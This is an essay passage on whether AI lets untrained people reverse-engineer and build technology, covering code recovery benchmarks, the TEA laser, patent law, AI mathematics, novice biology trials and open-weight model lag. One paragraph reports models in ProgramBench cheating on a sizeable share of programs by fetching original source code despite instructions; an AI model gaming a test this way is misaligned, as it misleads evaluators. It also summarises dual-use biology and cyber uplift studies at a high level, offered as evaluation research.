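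Most of these systems make only one pass. Human engineers compare their CAD model with the original and keep correcting it, and *CADReasoner* (Kabisov, Kirichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model trained to do the same. This approach seems promising, and I see no obstacle in principle to getting accurate shapes.

Even an accurate shape doesn't show the factory's tolerances or methods. Someone who measures one axle at 20.02 mm across still doesn't know whether the factory would have accepted 20.05 mm. The recovered design steps describe how someone might draw the axle on a screen, but they don't show whether the factory forged it or cut it on a lathe.

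### Software, the easiest case

AI ought to do best at working out how compiled software was made. A programmer writes source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Anyone who has the compiled program has the entire object as data, and can test a guess about it thousands of times at almost no cost. But the compiler drops the programmer's comments and often the names of variables and functions, and may rearrange the logic to make it run faster, so many different versions of the source code can produce the same program.

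Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared eight methods that use language models to recover source code. They compiled 500 functions (small pieces of a program) for nine kinds of processor under various settings, which gave 45,000 samples. Code recovered by the best method behaved like the original in 58% of cases, compared with 35% for the next best. Performance fell as the compiler rearranged the code more. The functions came from a public collection older than the models, so some may have been in the training data, and the true figures could be lower.

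All of those functions were in C, a language that recovery tools handle unusually well. In a smaller test with a general-purpose model, the recovered code behaved correctly for 47% of C functions but only 1 to 13% of functions in five other languages. Many of the C++ and Rust failures occurred because the code compiled but had the wrong interface, so the test program couldn't call it. Better tools might fix that fairly soon.

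General-purpose models did about as well in this study as models trained specially for the job, which supports the idea that one general AI could replace a specialist's tools. The model may not need to be very large either. *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) got a model with 1.3 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, past 50% on a different test that isn't directly comparable.

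With software, unlike with an axle, a copier can also compile the recovered code and check whether every byte matches the original. *Decaf* (2026) points out that this requires the original compiler and settings, but researchers can sometimes infer those from the program itself. Part of the manufacturing process is therefore recoverable, because the same compiler with the same settings normally produces the same output from the same code, while a furnace is less consistent.

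Working from behaviour alone is much harder. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 programs. The models could run each program and read its user documentation, but not its code, and had to write a program that did the same things. No model fully reproduced any of the programs. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the hidden tests on 3% of them. The models tended to write one long file where human programmers had used many. The models tested were those of spring 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

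In the main test the models had no internet access. When the researchers gave four models access and told them not to cheat, automated judges flagged three for cheating on 20 to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the original source code, which someone copying a program in practice would have no reason to avoid.

### The bomber and the laser

The Soviet Union kept several American B-29 bombers that made emergency landings there in 1944, and Stalin ordered a copy. Engineers took one aircraft apart, flew a second and kept a third for reference. Although they had nearly unlimited access to the aircraft, the work still involved some 900 factories and research institutes and 105,000 drawings. The design took a year, and by the end of the second year Soviet industry was producing twenty aircraft for trials. The copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered large-scale service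 by 1949.

Materials caused much of the difficulty. Soviet mills rolled aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses that didn't match the American ones, so engineers had to rework the structure, and industry had to start producing alloys it had never made. The Tu-4 also had a Soviet engine and Soviet guns. Even so, it weighed less than 1% more than the B-29. The engineers had found their own way to build the plane, without working out how Boeing did it. An AI might have saved them much of the drawing, but they would still have needed the mills and the 900 factories.

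Even the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure and looks much easier to copy, was hard to build from written sources alone. It cost between £500 and £2,000 in the early 1970s, and someone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, and the sociologist Harry Collins then studied how laboratories in Britain learned to make one. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had managed it using only written sources, though several had tried. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

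Collins later explained one cause in Physics Today's *Q&A* with him. People working from a circuit diagram, which didn't show how long the wires should be, put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This left a long wire between it and the top electrode. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close. The current in a wire can rise no faster than the voltage divided by the inductance (V/L), and a longer wire has more inductance. The laser needs a pulse too short for a spark to form, and the long wire made the current rise too slowly for such a short pulse.

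Builders could also worry about details that didn't matter. One British laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that the shape had to be very precise. It found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

This is the best-known evidence that tacit knowledge blocks copying, but it doesn't show that the block is permanent. Once somebody notices the problem with the wire, they can explain it in a sentence, and an AI that knows electrical engineering might spot it in a photograph. Scientists also withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins conceded that a laboratory could reinvent the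 laser without help, and two other laboratories had been no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

However, even the experts didn't fully understand the laser. One had four contradictory theories of how it worked. An AI can't learn from their papers what they never noticed. *Changing Order*, Collins's 1985 book, adds that nobody succeeded in building the laser by learning from a middleman who hadn't built one himself, and an AI that has only read about lasers is in much the same position. The study covers one device and a handful of laboratories, so it can't establish a general failure rate. Someone using an AI to copy a device would probably still need to build versions that fail, but would need fewer of them if the AI was good at working out why they failed.

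### What the law allows

Courts and legislatures have mostly allowed reverse engineering. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court treated it as a fair way to learn a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not count it as an improper means of acquiring one. An EU directive from the same year lets people study, dismantle and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession. A buyer's contract may still forbid reverse engineering, and copyright limits the copying of software.

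A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish how the invention works. In return, the inventor can stop others from making, using or selling it, generally for up to twenty years from filing, even if they worked it out independently. Someone who uses AI to learn exactly how a patented battery works may therefore still have no right to manufacture it.

American judges have defended copying even when it is very cheap. Florida banned boatbuilders from making a mould from a rival's finished hull and using it to produce identical hulls, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989). *Judicial Support for Reverse Engineering* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2007) quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's view that patent law balances promoting innovation against the value of imitation.

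### If copying became cheap

That balance depends partly on copying being slow. The law professor Pamela Samuelson and the economist Suzanne Scotchmer argued in 2002 that the consequences of allowing reverse engineering depend on how much time and money it takes. Suppose an unpatented invention costs £10 million to develop and earns £4 million a year until a rival copies it. A three-year lead brings in £12 million, so the invention is worth making. If AI cuts the lead to one year, the invention brings in £4 million and the inventor loses £6 million.

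But AI should make inventing cheaper too. If the same invention cost only £3 million to develop, a one-year lead would be enough. Cheap reverse engineering would also let people repair products that their makers no longer support, make compatible parts, and improve on each other's designs sooner. As the Tu-4 shows, knowing the design is only part of the work, so the inventor of anything hard to manufacture would keep some of the lead. The inventors most at risk are those whose products are expensive to develop but easy to manufacture.

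If reverse engineering became easy, companies would also change what they let people see, and some technology could become more secret than it is now. A firm that can no longer hide how its product works has more reason to patent it, which makes the details public. But if the firm's advantage lies in its manufacturing process, it has more reason to guard that process, because others can't work it out from the product. Software companies can run their programs on their own servers, so customers never receive the compiled code. Anyone copying the program would then face the much harder task that the models failed at in *ProgramBench*.

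Legislatures have dealt with cheap copying before. In 1984 the US Congress gave chip designers protection against cloning but let competitors study a chip's layout and use what they learned in an original design. In 1998 it gave boat hull designs limited protection. Similar rules could restore some of the inventor's lead in other industries without banning the study of products.

Such rules work best against factories, which are few and easy to find. If people could make things at home from designs an AI had recovered, a patent owner would face thousands of small copiers, most of them not worth suing. In Britain and Germany, private, non-commercial use doesn't infringe a patent.

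## What can people without training do with AI today?

Even with the legal right to make a patented battery in their garage, someone without a battery engineer's years of practice would still have to turn an AI's explanation into a battery that holds a charge. According to Premise 2, a general AI could make up for the missing practice by writing the code and directing the machines. AI has recently produced striking results in mathematics, software and biology, but in most cases a trained person chose the problem or caught the mistakes. Whether someone without training could have got the same results depends on how much the trained person contributed.

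### Mathematics from a single prompt

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 372 groups of results on problems that had no known solution. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of these problems completely and special cases of another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on roughly 9% of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000.

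A year earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager had similarly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. But the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

One of the new results concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, which depends on where a formula called the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis, unproven since 1859, is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's paper argues that none has a real part above 7/8. If so, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that allows an error of around 10¹⁴, while the Riemann hypothesis would allow only around 10⁸. The result is much weaker than the hypothesis,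 but nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

It is hard to tell how much expertise went into the prompts. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If so, the person who wrote the prompt contributed little beyond the question. But Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating the claim as unverified until other people can use the model. Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the zeta result did not follow the standard procedure and that people edited the paper to make it readable.

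Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the 4,000 problems itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specialised questions. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the mathematicians are right, picking problems worth attempting did not depend entirely on human experts.

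### Who checks the proof?

An untrained user with a 200-page proof would not know whether it was right. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, could help, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in it. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

Human readers have to check the rest. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen others. OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credited outside experts with finding the error in the three withdrawn papers. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the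 proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November 2026 more than half of the results still had no Lean proof.

A person still has to confirm that a Lean proof proves the right thing. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says the model may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians had spent a month studying the one that no computer had checked.

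Checking that Lean code states the right problem can be a much smaller job than checking a proof by hand. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Checking the Lean code still took five physicists, who said two weeks later that they were satisfied it stated the right problem. They didn't have to follow the argument, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

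AI is also getting faster at translating proofs into Lean. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours, Quanta Magazine reports. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a machine-checked proof of a 1979 conjecture about which calculations are inherently slow. Anthropic's proof passed checks by three independent programs, but nobody had yet documented a full review by human mathematicians, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

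If OpenAI releases its model, someone with no mathematical training may be able to request a proof and have a computer confirm it, but they would still struggle to know whether the proof was worth having. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant. Asking a second AI isn't a reliable substitute for asking an expert. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about the release, dismissed at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". A layperson who got that answer would have no way to tell which AI was right.

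Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because the work is done entirely in symbols and a computer can check whether a proof is valid. The AI doesn't need to measure anything, whereas in the orbit experiments good predictions did not establish which physical law produced the data.

### Whose discovery was it?

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem before OpenAI announced its solution. They allege that the company gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, some of the expertise behind the solution came from people who did not prompt the AI.

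A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, a group of proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells. A Copenhagen research group told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, since a model might add something useful to the findings researchers give it. But an untrained person couldn't get the same result by asking Claude the same question, because they wouldn't have four years of findings to give it.

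Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and two partners used about 2,000 AI agents to analyse measurements from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, looking for clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Anyone with access to the same data and agents could perhaps have started the analysis, but scientists had already done the experiments that produced the data, and other scientists will have to find out whether the clues are useful.

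*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents without such help on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with a different company's model gave a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and both companies have released stronger models since. Still, a user without training would have received the same finished-looking work without an expert to reject it.

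### Half a million lines of code

The clearest examples of AI doing the work itself are in software. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. He used AI to rewrite Bun in a different programming language, producing 535,496 lines in 11 days.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. At one second per line, looking at them all would take more than thirteen hours a day, so Sumner can't have checked most of the work by reading it closely. But he could compare what the new version did with what the old one did, and as Bun's creator he knew where a mistake would cause the most trouble. An amateur with the same AI could have produced the same half a million lines but would have had much less idea whether to trust them.

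People who don't program can get working software from AI. Lovable turns plain-language requests into web apps. In May 2025, Semafor reported that a scan of 1,645 apps built with Lovable had found 170 that let anyone see information about their users. An employee of a rival company ran the scan, and these tools have improved since. But a beginner is likely to miss this sort of mistake, because the app still works normally for its owner.

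AI may help people more when they already have some of the skills a task needs. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave a biology programming task to people who could program in Python but knew little biology. Those with AI scored an average of 0.778 out of 1, and those without it averaged 0.167. The AI could supply the biology, and the participants already knew enough about programming to run and fix the code it wrote.

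### A robot dog and a beach ball

Robots are a better test of premise 2 than software, because code that looks right can still make a robot crash. In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Fetch, in which two teams of four employees, none of them robotics specialists, each had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge.

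The teams began by steering the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read its camera and distance sensor, and write a program to drive it. Finally, they tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

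Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Claude's help also had drawbacks. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, partly because members pursued several ideas at once, some of which were distractions. Once, the team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and someone had to stop the robot before it got there.

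Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. With only one team on each side, differences between the people could account for much of the result. The participants also worked for an AI company and knew how to program, so Project Fetch measured how AI helps technical people enter an unfamiliar field. People without that background should not be expected to get the same benefit.

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language would serve a florist better. In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a step towards this, a model called π0.5 that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes. A user can ask it to put the dishes in the sink. But the company trained the model on many hours of people guiding robots through household chores, so the user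 relies on skills that other people demonstrated. Building a battery differs from those chores much more than doing them in a new kitchen does.

### Biology on a screen

The best evidence on untrained people comes from two studies of biology novices, both published in February 2026. Their results differ so much that they can seem contradictory.

Zhang and colleagues tested what novices could do at a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or without. Everyone could search the internet. Those with AI could also use several of the leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.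 Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the figure is an odds ratio. If p is the chance of a right answer, the odds are p/(1 − p). The calculation then goes:

Odds without AI: 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053

Odds with AI: 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

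Chance of a right answer with AI: 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 0.18

The novices were correct roughly three and a half times as often, a large uplift, but they were still wrong more than 80% of the time.

The questions were very hard, and experts also got most of them wrong. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. The novices beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison probably favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

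The AI supplied most of the expertise, and novices using it often did worse than the AI alone. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants may have rejected good answers as well as bad ones because they lacked training.

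One test gives weak evidence of the reverse, that the human helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The evidence is weak because a few participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, and the researchers therefore stopped collecting data for it early.

The novices couldn't easily tell when they were right. When they said they were 100% certain, they were correct about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

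### Biology at the bench

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Half came from biological fields, so many of them were new to the laboratory work but not to the subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

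Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial isn't known to cause disease. Nobody gave participants a protocol or told them which materials to choose. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

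The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, one of which was growing human cells:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells, among participants who met the attendance rule | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome. It did better at growing cells, but the difference was statistically significant only among participants who met the attendance rule. Across all participants, it narrowly missed the usual threshold. The AI group also finished growing cells about six days earlier.

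The first row includes only nine successes, far too few to show that AI doesn't help. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and the trial was large enough to detect a difference of that size. Far fewer people finished, which lowered the trial's statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like this one would have detected it only about 36% of the time. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

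Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, or no effect, but the estimated probability that AI helps at least a little was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. The participants' progress gives it some independent support. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far.

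The null result can therefore count against a very large effect but can't rule out a modest one. In this trial, mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, though they may have improved the beginners' skills somewhat.

### Why the two studies differ

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues' interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 when converted from odds into plain ratios, starting from 5% accuracy. That barely overlaps with Hong and colleagues' estimate of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical laboratory task. The age of the models doesn't explain the gap either, because both studies used much the same models.

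One difference is that the computer study gave people a well-defined question, while people in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, though a photograph could have shown the model what they couldn't describe. Using the AI more didn't predict success at growing cells.

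The models also made mistakes that beginners would have discovered only when their experiments failed. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA and other materials, the models often recommended the wrong ones, which an expert might have noticed before ordering. Participants with AI sent in their first requests sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right materials.

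The AI also had less to add because participants already had other good resources. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show how someone holds a flask or what healthy cells look like, which is much of the tacit knowledge that written answers leave out. Something similar happened in the computer study. On one long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference, with scores of 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. This result is only suggestive because the task had other flaws, including a missing part of the instructions. Still, AI should provide less uplift wherever people already have good alternatives.

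Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less than they had first thought, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Both studies are dated. The laboratory trial used the models of summer 2025, with GPT-5 arriving partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, according to Hindustan Times. Better models should recommend fewer wrong materials, and people are getting more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as an upper limit on what AI could do. No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, so how much current AI helps people in the laboratory is unknown and could well be more than the trial found.

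In some respects, the trial was also easier than starting from nothing in real life. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials that they didn't have to pay for. They did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine them into one project.

### Hiring the robot's hands

If untrained people are held back by a lack of hands-on skill, robots could do the laboratory work for them. In a remotely operated laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory and reported the results in February 2026. The model designed experiments to lower the cost of making a protein, the robots ran them, and the model used the measurements to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 small reactions, the cost had fallen by 40%.

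This is close to what Amodei meant by a virtual biologist. The model could learn from its failures, which the beginners in Boston found difficult, and it didn't have to pipette by hand. But people still prepared and loaded the materials, and Ginkgo's engineers had spent years building the system. The experiment also had a goal that a machine could measure, which many laboratory problems lack, so the results of each round showed whether the model was getting closer.

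For an untrained customer, a robot would solve only some of the difficulties that Hong and colleagues observed. The customer would no longer need steady hands, but the robot would carry out a mistaken order exactly as given. The customer would also have to pay for each run and persuade the laboratory to accept the work.

Automated laboratories can also misjudge their own results. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days with very little human help. Its software used X-ray diffraction patterns to judge whether each attempt had worked. Other chemists checked the patterns by hand and concluded that the software had misread many of them and that the laboratory had not made any new materials.

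## How quickly does a frontier capability reach everyone?

OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts without releasing the model that wrote them, so the public could read the proofs but not request new ones. According to premise 3, most people will eventually have what only one company has today. This spread, or diffusion, can happen in two ways. Other developers can train an equally good model once training is cheap enough, though small groups may wait years for that. They can also copy or borrow what the leader has built, which has recently taken months.

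### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens as training gets cheaper. Their model fits in one line:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function f_h gives the number of computing operations that money buys, and f_a gives the performance, p, of a model trained with that many operations. Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

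Both improvements have an access effect, because they lower the cost of a given level of performance and more people can afford it. They also have a performance effect, because a given budget buys more performance, for the biggest spenders as well as everyone else.

Suppose a model's score is 10 × log₁₀(spending × efficiency), so that every tenfold increase in either adds ten points. A leader spends $100 million and a follower spends $1 million. The last two columns show what happens if nobody can score above 90:

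| Efficiency | Leader | Follower | Leader, ceiling of 90 | Follower, ceiling of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The follower reaches the leader's old score of 80 but stays 20 points behind, unless scores have a ceiling. In that case, the leader stops gaining and the follower catches up. Software that reads handwritten digits reached this point in the early 2000s, when it passed 99% accuracy. Likewise, once an AI can diagnose every fault a kettle can have, a better AI is no more useful to the kettle's owner.

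A ceiling on performance at one task doesn't help much where people compete. If a tenant and a landlord are in court, both their AIs may write excellent arguments, but the slightly better one may still win. Pilz and colleagues give law and financial trading as examples of fields where a small lead can be worth a lot.

Leading developers also spend more on training over time, which widens the gap. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

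### From $100 million to $1 million

If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the cost of a capability falls a hundredfold in this many years:

t = ln(100) / ln(g)

A capability that costs $100 million to train would therefore cost less than $1 million after about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, or after about 2.6 years if it rises sixfold each year. That is still far more than a household could afford, and reaching $1,000 would take another 6.3 years at the slower rate or 3.9 at the faster one.

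The older evidence suggests the slower rate. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, a factor of about 3.2 a year. But the first figure is for a narrow task and the second is Mosaic's claim about its own work, so neither reliably indicates how fast the cost of a model that does advanced science would fall.

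Newer figures are harder to interpret. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It scored about the same on Epoch's capability index as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier and used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. This 86-fold reduction is implausible as a general rate of progress, because it would mean that efficiency was rising more than a thousandfold a year. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used its computing power less efficiently than Moonshot did. Moonshot may also have benefited from other companies' models.

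### Skipping the schedule

Developers can get such help through distillation, in which they ask a stronger model many questions and train their own model on its answers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that distillation is widely believed to have driven much of the recent progress of Chinese AI companies, though several of them deny it. A developer that distils doesn't have to discover everything the leader discovered. But it can't distil a model it can't question, so a company that keeps its best model to itself, as OpenAI did with the mathematics model, also prevents others from distilling it.

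Ordinary users don't need to train a model, since they can use a closed one on the day it launches or download an open-weight one. Someone might also steal a closed model's weights and publish them, which would have the same effect as an open release.

The cost of training is therefore a poor predictor of how long the public has to wait, because it takes only one developer that can afford the training and is willing to release the weights. The wait depends more on how far such developers are behind the leaders.

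### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

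The answer also depends on the test. There are at least four different estimates of how far GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, lags behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index that combines many public tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used its own set of evaluations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only computer security.

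| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Index of public tests (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short security tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Simulated attacks on networks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025, so the gap on security tasks had narrowed. AISI warns against applying its results to other subjects, and considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

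### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot made its next big model, Kimi K3, available online on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. It looked very close to the frontier on general tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, put it within three points of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest closed models at the time.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on hard security tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the two government institutes, tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of success, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The strongest models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5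 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, may explain the uneven results. A model trained this way on a closed model would learn less about attacking computers, because closed models often refuse such requests. The institutes switched off those safeguards when they tested the American models, so a member of the public using the normal versions might have got more help with such a task from Kimi K3, although it was the weaker model.

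In the most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and that the company's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was only 64 days behind. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

The lag measured on an open model's release day grows daily until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been out for 29 days by 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and companies may have had stronger ones in private for some time.

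Nobody knows whether the lag will keep shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months on security tasks. Tom's Hardware thinks Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind, because the US government has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips and American companies are getting better at blocking distillation. So far, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag doesn't fit that forecast, but Moonshot may have trained the model before the restrictions had much effect.

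### The same score, a different model

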